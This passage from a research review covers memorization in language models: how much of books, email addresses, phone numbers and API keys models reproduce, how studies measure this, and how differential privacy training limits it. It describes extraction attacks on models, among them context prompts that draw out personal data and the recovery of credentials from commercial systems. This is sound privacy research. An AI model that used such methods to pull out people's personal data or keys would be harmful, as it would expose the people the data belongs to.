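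The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which means the most predictable stretch of unseen prose still had between 70 and 90 bits of surprise. By this standard, the model had memorized more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). It had memorized almost none of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although that was also in the training data. A census has no false-positive rate, because overlapping stretches of one book aren't independent samples. But the result doesn't depend on borderline cases. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold 100,000-fold, the first three figures fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

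A probability of 10⁻²¹ can be strong evidence that a model memorized a passage, but it is too low for anyone to extract the text in practice. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage *extractably memorized* only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a realistic number of attempts will almost certainly produce it. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

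That boundary depends on the extraction method as well as the model. A systematic search that uses about as much computation as 20 random samples recovered some passages that 100,000 random samples probably wouldn't. These passages made up 1.8% of the book.

The difference between memorized and extractable text may matter in court. If a model contains a copy of a work, then downloading the model makes another copy, even if nobody generates the text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two conflicting decisions from 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training images. American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract,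 which would make the 12.3% more relevant than the 68.5%.

### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Morris and colleagues argue that generating a string doesn't prove that a model memorized it, because the right prompt can make a model output almost anything. Some researchers limit the prompt's length or allow only the words that preceded the text in training. Morris and colleagues reply that neither rule separates memorization from good prediction.

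Developers usually decide whether a text is in a dataset by looking for shared runs of n tokens. Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment had exposed a weakness in this definition, which they then deliberately exploited by fine-tuning models on datasets that shared no run of n tokens with a target text. One method was to include many shorter fragments of the text. The models learned to complete all six target texts. Liu and colleagues conclude that no choice of n makes the definition reliable, because a model can learn a text from a dataset that contains no long run of it.

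Cooper and colleagues answer that a near-copy is effectively training data. If a model completes a famous passage from the US Constitution after someone has deleted one exact version from the training data, they say, it has memorized the passage from the other versions. They add that neither team removed near-copies of training data from the text it treated as unseen. They also argue that calibration accounts for any remaining effects. Anything that helps a model reproduce text whether or not it saw the text, such as arithmetic, repetition or copying from the prompt, also raises the scores of the controls, which raises the threshold.

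The kind of text involved supports the first answer. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the first steps of the deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B and found that the memorized sequences were especially likely to be licences or other boilerplate. Such text circulates in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact wording leaves many others behind. Liu and colleagues' results also support this answer, since very few completions survived once they deleted partial matches too.

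Morris and colleagues found that models trained on large datasets completed training and test sequences at the same rate, but the objection also changes how to read this result. They had removed exact duplicates, but near-copies of training sequences may have remained in the test set. If those raised the completion rate on test sequences, the baseline was too high, and some completions that looked like ordinary prediction were memorized. Nobody has shown how large this effect was.

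Cooper and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that producing a training sequence isn't enough to show memorization, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that models complete long, unpredictable texts without any source in the data. A text that appears in the training data only in short pieces is a hard case for both. Cooper and colleagues look for a training sequence close to the whole target, so by their rule such a text would count as unseen. But together the pieces contained the text's content, so a model that can reassemble them has retained it, and whether the details appeared in one piece hardly matters to the person they describe.

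Calibration can't settle every case either, because good controls don't always exist. Cooper and colleagues point out that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story to compare with the old ones. Researchers can use other detective fiction as the control, but then they have to state their claim relative to that looser baseline.

### What a short match can prove

A match on a shorter string is weaker evidence that the model retained the text. When OLMo 2 32B generated only one token by greedy decoding, it was correct for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones.

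Short matches can add up to a large share of a book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned chatbots could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books. The figure counts every run of five or more words that occurs in both the book and the output, and the output was about 100 times as long as the book. The prompts were detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper objects that a phrase like "two cups on the table" may be a coincidence or come from words in the summary, and that the study did not test unseen books for comparison to find out how often this happens. Cooper does accept the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as extraction.

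Phone numbers present the same problem. Suppose a researcher collects a million ten-digit numbers from a model's output and checks them against a directory of a million real ones. That makes a trillion pairs, and since there are ten billion possible numbers, about 100 pairs will match by chance even if the model writes random digits. More will match if the same area codes are common in both lists. The researcher could report these matches as leaked phone numbers even if the model has retained none.

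The same match is much stronger evidence if the researcher asks for one particular person's number and the first answer is right. A random guess would succeed once in ten billion attempts, or once in ten million if the prompt includes the area code. The strength of the evidence depends on how many bits the match contains after subtracting those the prompt supplies and allowing for the number of attempts and comparisons. A common first name contains only about 7 bits, so a correct one proves little however the researcher obtained it.

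The 50-token minimum is a rule of thumb for prose and works poorly for keys. A Google API key is only about 30 tokens long, but if its characters are random it contains 210 bits, far more than the 70 to 90 bits in the most predictable unseen stretches in the census. If the researcher compared a million keys from a model's output with a million real ones, the chance of any accidental match would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. A single match would therefore show that the model or its prompt contained the key.

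Controls are also easy to find for keys, because a researcher can generate as many unseen ones as necessary. The researcher can even skip this step and use the arithmetic for random strings to calculate the chance that an unseen key would score as high as the real one. The key in the earlier example has 40 of its 210 bits of surprise left, so in Cooper and colleagues' terms it is memorized but too improbable to be extractable.

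## Names, emails, phone numbers and keys in real models

Researchers who test released models on personal data often put a person's name in the prompt and check whether the model supplies the right email address or phone number, because producing a correct name is weak evidence of what a model has retained. This kind of prompt contains cues to the answer. Two studies from early 2026 treated these cues very differently and reached almost opposite conclusions about how much personal data models memorize.

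### Recall from context and recall from a name

Huang and colleagues (2022) say that a model has *memorized* an email address if it has retained the string containing it, and can *associate* the address with its owner if it has retained the link between the two. With greedy decoding, the largest GPT-Neo produced 8.8% of the Enron addresses when prompted with their context, but at most 1.24% when prompted with a name and no domain.

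The addresses it completed from context were mostly common ones, with a median of 30 occurrences, compared with six for all 3,238 addresses. The smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, got only 1.1% right from the same context.

Huang and colleagues considered the practical danger low because anyone who has the context from a public dataset can already read the address there, and outsiders don't have the context from a private one. But they warned that a model might still write out an address by accident.

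As a check, they repeated their most successful name prompt, which imitates the header of a forwarded message, with an equal number of Enron addresses that don't occur in the training data. Accuracy fell from 1.24% (40 addresses) to 0.19% (about six). The model therefore seems to have gotten most of the 40 right because it had seen those addresses in training.

### How much of an address the prompt gives away

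Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks of personal data are good guesses. They tested three multilingual models, the largest of which was mGPT3-13B, with 13 billion parameters. They took about 48,750 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number, in 32 languages, from the models' training data, a public collection of web text. They gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number and checked whether greedy decoding produced it.

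They also scored how much of each item the prompt had already given away. For an email address, the score works out as

cue = (longest run shared with the part before the @ + longest run shared with the domain) / (length of both parts)

A shared run is an unbroken string of characters that also occurs in the prompt. The count ignores capitalization, punctuation and endings such as ".org".

Suppose the prompt is "The email of Maria Keller is" and the address is maria.keller@northgate.org. All 11 letters of "mariakeller" occur in the prompt as one run. The longest run that the nine letters of "northgate" share with the prompt is "th", from the word "The", so the cue is (11 + 2)/20 = 0.65. If the prompt also mentioned the firm Northgate, the cue would be 1. If the address were mk1987@northgate.org instead, the cue with the original prompt would be (1 + 2)/15 = 0.2.

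mGPT3-13B reproduced 527 email addresses, or 1.08%, and 118 phone numbers, or 0.23%. The average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only items with a cue below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

The explanation is very convincing for phone numbers. Luo and colleagues read through the successful cases and found that many prompts contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed from the target by only a digit or two. If a page lists a fax number as +1 202 555 0143 and the phone number ends in 0144, the prompt supplies ten of the 11 digits in one run, for a cue of 0.91. The model then has to find one digit, which takes 3.3 bits. Half of the 118 numbers came from French pages, which had many of these near-duplicates.

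The models did even worse when the prompt gave a name without the original context. Across six prompt wordings, mGPT3-13B produced 172 correct email addresses, a rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most built from the owner's name in a common way. It also produced 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, and each time the prompt included an email address that contained the phone number's digits.

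Luo and colleagues also asked for lists of phone numbers without naming anybody. mGPT3-13B wrote 2,074 numbers that matched real ones, or 0.28% of its output, which implies that it wrote about 740,000 in total. With that many numbers, some would match by chance, so the 2,074 matches don't measure how many numbers the model had retained. None of the matches were among the numbers it had completed from context.

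### What a cue can't rule out

The best evidence for Luo and colleagues' conclusion is a comparison with unseen data. They collected 16,826 further items in the same way and removed any whose email address occurred in the training data. At every cue level, the models reproduced the remaining items about as often as the training items. If the models had memorized many of the training addresses, they should have reproduced the training items clearly more often.

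If the success rate on unseen addresses was also about 1%, chance variation between samples of these sizes could still hide a gap of nearly 0.2 percentage points, or about 90 memorized addresses out of 48,750.

Luo and colleagues go further and require a low cue for any claim of memorization. This is reasonable if the only evidence is one correct answer, because a high cue could also explain that answer. But a model can store an address that it could also have guessed. Of the 40 addresses that Huang and colleagues recovered with the imitation header, 36 followed a standard pattern, and a strict cue limit would exclude many of them. Yet the same prompt recovered only about six unseen addresses, which suggests that the model had stored most of those guessable addresses. The comparison isn't perfect, because the training addresses came only from domains that appeared at least three times.

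The cue also counts characters, when it should count bits of information. Maria Keller's address has a cue of 0.65 even though the prompt doesn't mention her employer, Northgate. If a million firms are equally likely, naming the right one takes about 20 bits. A model that gets it right has probably retained something about where she works, but a cue limit of 0.5 would exclude this case.

The score can also be too low. For keller.maria@northgate.org, the name supplies every letter before the @, but the cue is only 0.40 because the longest shared run there is "keller".

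A few correct answers remain even under a strict limit. mGPT3-13B reproduced one Belarusian email address with a cue of zero and one English phone number with a cue of 0.20. If the phone number has ten digits, that cue covers two of them, and a guess at the other eight would be right once in 100 million attempts. The model had almost certainly retained the number, unless it was a stock placeholder or the prompt contained its digits in several shorter pieces. "Near zero" therefore means that such cases are rare in this sample, not absent.

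Other measures don't fully separate email addresses the model stored from those it worked out. Tiwari and colleagues compare the probability of a continuation after its original opening with its probability in general. An address built from the owner's name passes that test in both cases, because the name makes the address more likely. A better control would be a colleague at the same firm who isn't in the training data and whose address is equally easy to guess from the prompt. The conformal test could then show whether the model does better on the people it was trained on.

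Luo and colleagues also tried eight membership inference methods on passages containing email addresses, and all performed only slightly better than chance. The stronger attacks by Hayes and colleagues showed that such a failure is poor evidence that a model has retained nothing.

### One email address in five

A month after Luo and colleagues' paper, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) described memorization of personal data as "rampant". The researchers searched the Pile, the public collection used to train the Pythia models, for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on a network. They checked a sample of the results by hand, which left 483 genuine items. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding.

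Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest model tested (160 million parameters) reproduced 2.7%. The percentages for each type imply the following counts.

| Type | Items | Reproduced by Pythia-160m | Reproduced by Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 5 | 42 |
| IP addresses | 127 | 6 | 18 |
| Phone numbers without a country code | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 1 | 4 |

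The rates for email and IP addresses rose with model size. There were too few phone numbers to show a trend, but models again reproduced them less often than email addresses. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same difference in two small models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Neither model gave any phone number in the training data even a 10% chance of appearing, while a few email addresses passed that threshold.

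Subramani and colleagues also scored partial matches, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's output into the correct string. With a prompt of only ten tokens, Pythia-6.9b still averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they take as evidence of memorization. But an output of jonas.weber@northgate.org would score at least 0.54 if the correct address were maria.keller@northgate.org, even though it names the wrong person. Similarly, the model got the area code right for 20% of the phone numbers without a country code but the whole number right for only 3%. Even a correct area code may only reflect a town mentioned in the prompt.

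### Why the rates differ

| Study | Model | Email addresses reproduced | Phone numbers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 8.8% of 3,238 | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues, 32 languages | mGPT3, 13 billion | 1.08% of about 48,750 | 0.23% |
| Luo and colleagues, Enron emails | GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.95% of about 35,000 | Not tested |
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 19.6% of 214 | 4.2% of 142 |

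Differences in language, model size and training data don't explain the gap between the two 2026 studies. In English alone, mGPT3-13B reproduced 21 of 2,000 email addresses, again about 1%. GPT-J is nearly as large as the largest Pythia model tested and was trained on the same data, yet it completed fewer than 1% of the Enron addresses.

The choice of addresses probably matters more. Luo and colleagues tested more than ten times as many Enron addresses as Huang and colleagues but got a similar number correct, 333 from GPT-J compared with 285 from GPT-Neo. If a model can complete only a few hundred frequently repeated addresses, the percentage depends mainly on how many rare ones the researchers include. Subramani and colleagues sampled from five kinds of source to cover more varied text, so their rates may not match those for the whole Pile.

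Neither 2026 study reports how often each item occurred in the training data. A programmer's address in a software licence may occur in thousands of files, while a plumber's may occur on one web page. The planted biographies showed how much repetition can affect extraction. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) also found that extraction increases with repetition and model size, and recommends removing repeated personal information from training data first.

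The success rule also affects the figures. Luo and colleagues let the models write only 15 new tokens, so a longer address could not count as a success. Subramani and colleagues, on the other hand, did not control for cues in their prompts and had no unseen items for comparison. Some of the 80-token prompts may have contained the owner's name and firm, or even the same address a few lines earlier.

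Some IP addresses are in common use, such as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. A model can write that address without having retained anything about a person. The detector's published rules don't remove such addresses, although the people who checked the sample may have removed them.

So 13.6% is an upper estimate of what Pythia-6.9b had retained and could reproduce from these prompts, and the near-zero rate under a cue limit is a lower estimate for mGPT3-13B. Checking the six phone numbers that Pythia-6.9b reproduced would help narrow the range. Chance can't explain them, even with the area code given. If the prompts didn't contain the remaining digits and the numbers weren't stock examples, the model must have retained all six. The 42 email addresses would need to be compared with unseen addresses that have equally strong cues.

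### Real and invented keys

Cues are a much smaller problem for access keys, because no name or firm helps to predict a random string. Public code also contains many secrets that a model can learn from. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024. About one public repository in 22 contained at least one.

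The 200 Google keys that Nie and colleagues compared in 2024 belonged to a set of 622 secrets written by StarCoder2-15B. The others were 200 test keys for the payment company Stripe, 200 identifiers for Tencent's cloud service and 22 Google client identifiers. Half the secrets in each group were real and half were invented.

The contrast in token probabilities between real and invented Google keys also appeared for every other type of secret, and the differences were statistically significant. In real secrets, usually only the first few tokens had low probabilities. After that, the chosen token was usually much more likely than the next most likely one.

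We would expect this pattern if the model has stored some keys but the surrounding code doesn't determine which one comes next. Suppose it has stored 100 keys that are equally likely at that point. Identifying one takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The first one or two characters usually identify the key, and the model can then predict the rest with near certainty. A model that has learned only the format can't do this, because each further character still takes 6 bits to specify.

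Invented keys show *structural learning*, which means learning patterns that many examples share. StarCoder2-15B filled the gaps with key-like strings, though the researchers helped by supplying the opening, fixing the length and blocking invalid characters. If a model outputs a real key that wasn't in the prompt, that shows retention, because knowing what keys look like isn't enough to produce a working one.

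However, StarCoder2-15B's knowledge of the form was incomplete. A model that knew only the format, and knew it perfectly, would treat every character as equally likely, but StarCoder2-15B often produced repeating strings such as "2-2-2-2". Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, so an invented key can also contain high-probability tokens, and a few such tokens are not enough to show that a key is real.

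Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, found the same kind of repetition in keys invented by a model they had fine-tuned. Among 100 genuine keys from each of five providers, hardly any contained the same run of four characters twice. This is expected if keys are random, since a string of 35 characters drawn from 64 symbols has only about one chance in 34,000 of containing such a repeat. The model had learned which characters a key may contain but not that they should look random.

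In the 2024 study, Nie and colleagues checked the secrets on the live services and on GitHub, but not against the training data. A key that its owner had cancelled and deleted would therefore count as invented even if the model had memorized it, so some of the 311 "invented" secrets may be retained ones. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment because they chose the keys for fine-tuning and knew which ones the model had seen.

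The number of files containing a type of secret is a poor guide to whether a model will reproduce secrets of that type. Nie and colleagues found 277 files with Tencent identifiers and 262 with similar Alibaba ones, yet StarCoder2-15B produced at least 100 real Tencent identifiers and no real Alibaba ones. They don't explain the difference, but it would arise if developers had copied a few Tencent identifiers into many files while each Alibaba one appeared only once.

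### Secrets in newer code models

Experiments with planted secrets support the view that repeated data is more likely to leak. *PrivCode* (2025) planted names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses and passwords in code used for fine-tuning, and reports that CodeQwen1.5-7B leaked all five types when there were ten copies of each item. The average number of leaked IP addresses rose from 0 with five copies to 26 with ten, but only to 32.5 with 100. Items with a distinctive format, such as email addresses and passwords, were more likely to leak than names, because many other names fit the same place in a program.

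*PrivCode++* (2026) also reports leakage of up to 100% when the training data contained 100 copies of a secret. Leakage was greatest when the secret appeared in both the user's instruction and the code. Some of that leakage may be copying from the instruction, if the test instructions still contained the secret.

Zhao and colleagues report recovering credentials from three deployed commercial systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though these systems return only text and hide their probabilities. A company therefore can't rely on hiding the probabilities to protect keys that its model has retained. Zhao and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that tracked code models through fine-tuning and linked the models' confidence in a key's tokens during training to whether the key could later be extracted.

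A working key in a chatbot's answer may have come from the user rather than the model's training data. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched 82,843 ChatGPT conversations that contained code and found 1,380 with strings resembling secrets. They removed placeholders with a classifier, checked the rest by hand, and were left with 111 conversations containing real secrets. In 84 of those, the user had supplied the secret. These 84 conversations contained only 34 different keys, because some users had pasted the same key repeatedly. The source of the secrets in the other 27 is unclear, so they aren't evidence that ChatGPT had memorized anything.

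According to *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), models asked for login code tend to write a complete program with a dummy value where the secret belongs. People answering the same questions often leave that part to the reader. A model that writes a dummy value has learned part of a program's structure, namely that a secret is needed at that point. It can learn this without a real key or knowledge of a key's exact format. The habit also creates a security risk, because users learn from it to keep secrets in their code, where they may later publish them by mistake.

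### Harm that needs no retention

A model can expose someone's email address without having seen it. Huang and colleagues' control program, given only a name and a firm's domain, guessed the first initial followed by the last name. It was right for 510 of 3,238 people (16%), slightly more than the largest GPT-Neo model. Because this rule is widely known, the model adds little to what a spammer could already do.

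Wrong guesses can also cause harm. If a user asks a model for Maria Keller's email address and it answers maria.keller@gmail.com, that address may well belong to a different Maria Keller. A message sent there would then reach a stranger, even though the model has retained nothing about either person.

Inference about personal attributes is more serious. Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) that language models can infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues, as *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) recounts. For example, someone who complains online that the tram was late again and that their daughter's Abitur, the German school-leaving exam, starts on Monday is probably a middle-aged parent in a German city. A patient person could work this out too, but a model can do it for millions of posts at little cost.

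Makhlouf and colleagues separate this risk from memorization because the writer's personal information comes from the prompt. The training data supplies only general knowledge, such as which countries hold which examinations. A model that retained no personal data could still make the inference, and a comparison between people in the training data and people outside it would show no difference. Better training methods can reduce what a model keeps about individuals, but they can't remove this ability without removing ordinary knowledge about the world.

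A model can also reveal personal facts by inferring them from text it has memorized. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs that revealed facts about a user only indirectly. The models memorized the logs but didn't directly give the correct description of the user a higher probability. They could still sometimes infer the description from the memorized logs, though with low accuracy. An auditor who searched the training data for explicit personal details and tested the model only on those would miss this kind of leak.

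## Training with differential privacy

To make a model learn formats without retaining individual records, a developer can limit how much any one record changes the model during training. *Differential privacy* (DP) is a mathematical definition of such a limit. A DP guarantee holds against every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment can only show that particular attacks failed. The guarantee is strongest for a secret that occurs once in the training data, and it weakens quickly with each further copy. DP also makes the model less accurate, because the same limit applies to facts that the developer wants the model to retain.

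### The definition

Training involves chance, for instance in how software picks the examples for each step, so one dataset can lead to many different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are the same except for one item, and let A be a training method. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use the standard definition, which goes back to work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of outcomes O,

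P(A(D) in O) ≤ exp(ε) × P(A(D′) in O) + δ

An outcome can be anything that depends on the finished model, such as a thief studying its parameters and then naming Maria Keller's phone number. One item can make that outcome at most exp(ε) times as likely, where exp(ε) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power epsilon (ε). If ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare events that this limit doesn't cover. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

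The two datasets differ by one item, called the *privacy unit*, which can be a sequence of tokens, a document or everything one person wrote. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, and nothing anyone does to the finished model can weaken it without using the training data again.

### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually meet this definition with DP-SGD, an algorithm that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. In ordinary training, software computes a *gradient* for each batch of examples, a list of numbers that shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch. With DP-SGD, each training step goes as follows:

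1. The software picks a random batch, usually by giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It *clips* each gradient. If a gradient is longer than a fixed maximum, the software shrinks it to that length but keeps its direction.
4. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve, to every number in the result.
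5. It updates the parameters with this noisy average.

Clipping limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise masks the influence that remains. An accounting program then calculates the total privacy loss from the batch size, dataset size, amount of noise and number of steps. Choosing batches at random keeps the total low because an attacker can't tell which steps used a particular example. In practice, developers choose ε and δ first, then use the program to find the smallest amount of noise that achieves them.

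### Why a shared format survives the noise

VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, provides realistic numbers for an example. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), describes training for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. If the largest contribution that a single sequence can make to an update has length 1, the noise added at each step had a standard deviation of 0.61 in any one direction.

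The dataset's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence appeared about four times during training. If a sequence pushes the model in the same direction each time, its pushes total at most about 4. The noise partly cancels out, so over 100,000 steps it totals 0.61 × √100,000, or about 190. That is enough to hide a key that occurs in only one sequence.

Suppose that one sequence in 10,000 contains a Google API key, so each batch has about 52 of them. Even if only a hundredth of each push goes towards learning the format, those parts add up to about 0.5 per step and 52,000 over all of training, about 270 times the noise. The random characters of the 52 keys push in unrelated directions, so they don't build up like this. This calculation is rough because real optimizers rescale the updates and gradients change as a model learns, but it shows why a model can learn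 the common format despite the noise but not a single key.

Training with differential privacy (DP) makes it hard for a model to learn a format that only a few sequences share. Feldman proved that a learner must memorize rare kinds of example to be accurate, and DP training reduces accuracy on those examples. If the training data contain one record from an obscure clinic, a model trained with DP can't learn the format of the clinic's record numbers any better than it can learn the patient's number.

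### The limit for one phone number

VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a single sequence as the privacy unit. Suppose one training sequence contains a random ten-digit number. If that sequence had been missing, a single guess at the number would succeed with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the model was like. With the sequence included, the probability is at most

7.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

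The number initially had 33.2 bits of surprise, and at least 30.1 remain, so the model can't have retained enough to be useful to a thief.

If several sequences contain the number, we have to remove them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. This is called *group privacy*. For k sequences and a blind guess that succeeds with probability p, the limit is

exp(kε) × p + δ × (1 + exp(ε) + exp(2ε) + … + exp((k − 1)ε))

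| Sequences containing the number | Highest possible chance that one guess is right |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 160 million |
| 4 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 7 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 12 or more | No limit |

With seven copies, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than a million times the chance of a blind guess. With twelve, the formula gives a value above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance at all. The real chance may be far lower in both cases.

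Making a secret longer protects it less than one might expect. The chance of guessing a 210-bit key blind is practically zero, but if one training sequence contains the key, δ alone allows a chance of about 1 in 9 billion. By 13 copies, the δ term exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of guessing the key either. DP also can't make an easily guessed fact secret, because it limits only how much the model adds to a guess. Under the same guarantee, a single training sequence containing a person's birthday could raise the chance of guessing it from 1 in 365 to about 2%.

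### What counts as one item

The seven-copy row describes a case that can occur in VaultGemma's training data. Its developers sampled documents from many sources and gave some more weight, so the same document could occur up to seven times, although for most sources the number was fewer than three. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues note that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units. Copies of a number on other web pages also count separately. In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain informally that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply it if many sequences contain relevant information.

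Researchers noticed early on that protecting each training example separately does little to protect the person who wrote the text. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) points out that every word a person types can count as an example, so one user may contribute thousands. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the case of a bank account number that recurs across one customer's records, and recommends protecting whole users or larger groups whenever possible. Sinha and McKenna agree that this is better when the data shows who wrote what, which web text often doesn't.

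A developer can protect users in two main ways. One is to keep the ordinary algorithm and use group privacy to convert its guarantee into one for users, which results in a much larger ε or requires much more noise. The other is to change the algorithm to clip each user's combined contribution. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares the two approaches, as well as ways of choosing which of a user's records to include. A larger privacy unit also means fewer units. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that this effectively shrinks the dataset, and that dataset size is one of the main factors determining how good a guarantee the developer can get.

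But even protection for whole users covers only what each person wrote. If five colleagues mention Maria Keller's illness in their emails, removing all of hers leaves the information in place. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no way of dividing up language data solves this problem, because people share secrets in groups whose boundaries shift, and a secret that many people know may still be private. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) distinguish between protecting the people who wrote a text and protecting the people it is about. They think protecting the writers is still a reasonable substitute in practice, since most sensitive content doesn't circulate widely.

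### What leaks in practice

Lukas and colleagues measured how much personal data leaks from models trained with DP. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, both without DP and with DP at an ε of 8. Then they generated about 4 million tokens from each model without a prompt and searched the output for names and other personal data from the training set, excluding anything that GPT-2 also produced before fine-tuning.

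For the court cases, the largest model in this test leaked 23% of the personal data without DP and 3% with it. DP cut the figure from 7.2% to 2.3% for the emails and from 13.6% to 6.5% for the reviews. The ordinary models sometimes leaked items that occurred once in the training data, but the DP models never did. The DP model trained on emails leaked no real phone numbers, but it leaked email addresses, which usually resemble their owners' names.

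That pattern suggests that some of the remaining leakage was form, because a model can produce common names and rule-based addresses without having retained them. Lukas and colleagues didn't compare the results with names from cases outside the training data, so we can't tell how many of the 3% the model had retained. The same doubt applies to another of their tests, in which a name was removed from a court case and an attacker had to pick it out of 100 candidates. The attacker succeeded 70% of the time without DP and 8% with it, compared with 1% for random guessing. Some of the difference between 8% and 1% could come from clues in the text, such as the person's nationality.

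They also tried *scrubbing*, which means using software to replace personal data with placeholders before training. This cut extraction to 0%, but they used the same kind of software to identify personal data in the outputs, so anything it had missed in the training data would also have been missing from the count. Scrubbing did little to hide which sentences were in the training set. An attacker trying to tell training sentences from unseen ones scored 0.82 against the scrubbed model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.96 against the unprotected model and 0.5 against the one trained with both scrubbing and DP.

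In a more recent experiment, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled how many copies of each item the training data contained. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, with 1 to 50 copies of each planted item. They trained every model three times, gave it the text that preceded each item and counted how often greedy decoding produced the item. One task in the ordinary examples, listing all the personal data in a passage, depends on form.

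| Model | Items extracted, of 2,400, without DP | With clipping only | With DP at ε = 5 | Score for listing personal data, without DP and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 831 | 364 | 0 | 0.989, 0.789 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 | 0.993, 0.828 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 175 | 218 | 0 | 0.967, 0.745 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 129 | 109 | 0 | 0.965, 0.634 |

Noor and colleagues found that clipping without noise often delayed extraction but didn't prevent it. When items appeared 50 times in the training data, LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced all of them, and Gemma-3-1B reproduced 83%, compared with 62% without clipping. VaultGemma's private pre-training didn't protect the fine-tuning data either. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reproduced 46% of the items that appeared 50 times.

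The models trained with DP reproduced none of the planted items, even in ten random samples per item. With no successes in 96,000 samples, the average chance per sample was probably below 1 in 30,000. An item could have become much more predictable to a model without being reproduced in this test, but the losses suggest otherwise. On average, the DP models predicted the planted items hardly better than similar items they had never seen. Protection was therefore much stronger than the guarantee required, since group privacy gives no useful limit for 50 copies at an ε of 5.

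The last column shows that the models could still list most of the personal data in a passage, although they had retained no detectable planted item. This would suggest learning form without content if they had learned the skill under DP. We can't tell how much of it they did, because all four had already seen many email addresses and phone numbers in pre-training and there is no score from before fine-tuning. Other skills declined more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets a third of the answers right, LLaMA-3.2-1B fell from 79% to 47% and VaultGemma from 54% to 32%.

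### A model pre-trained with DP

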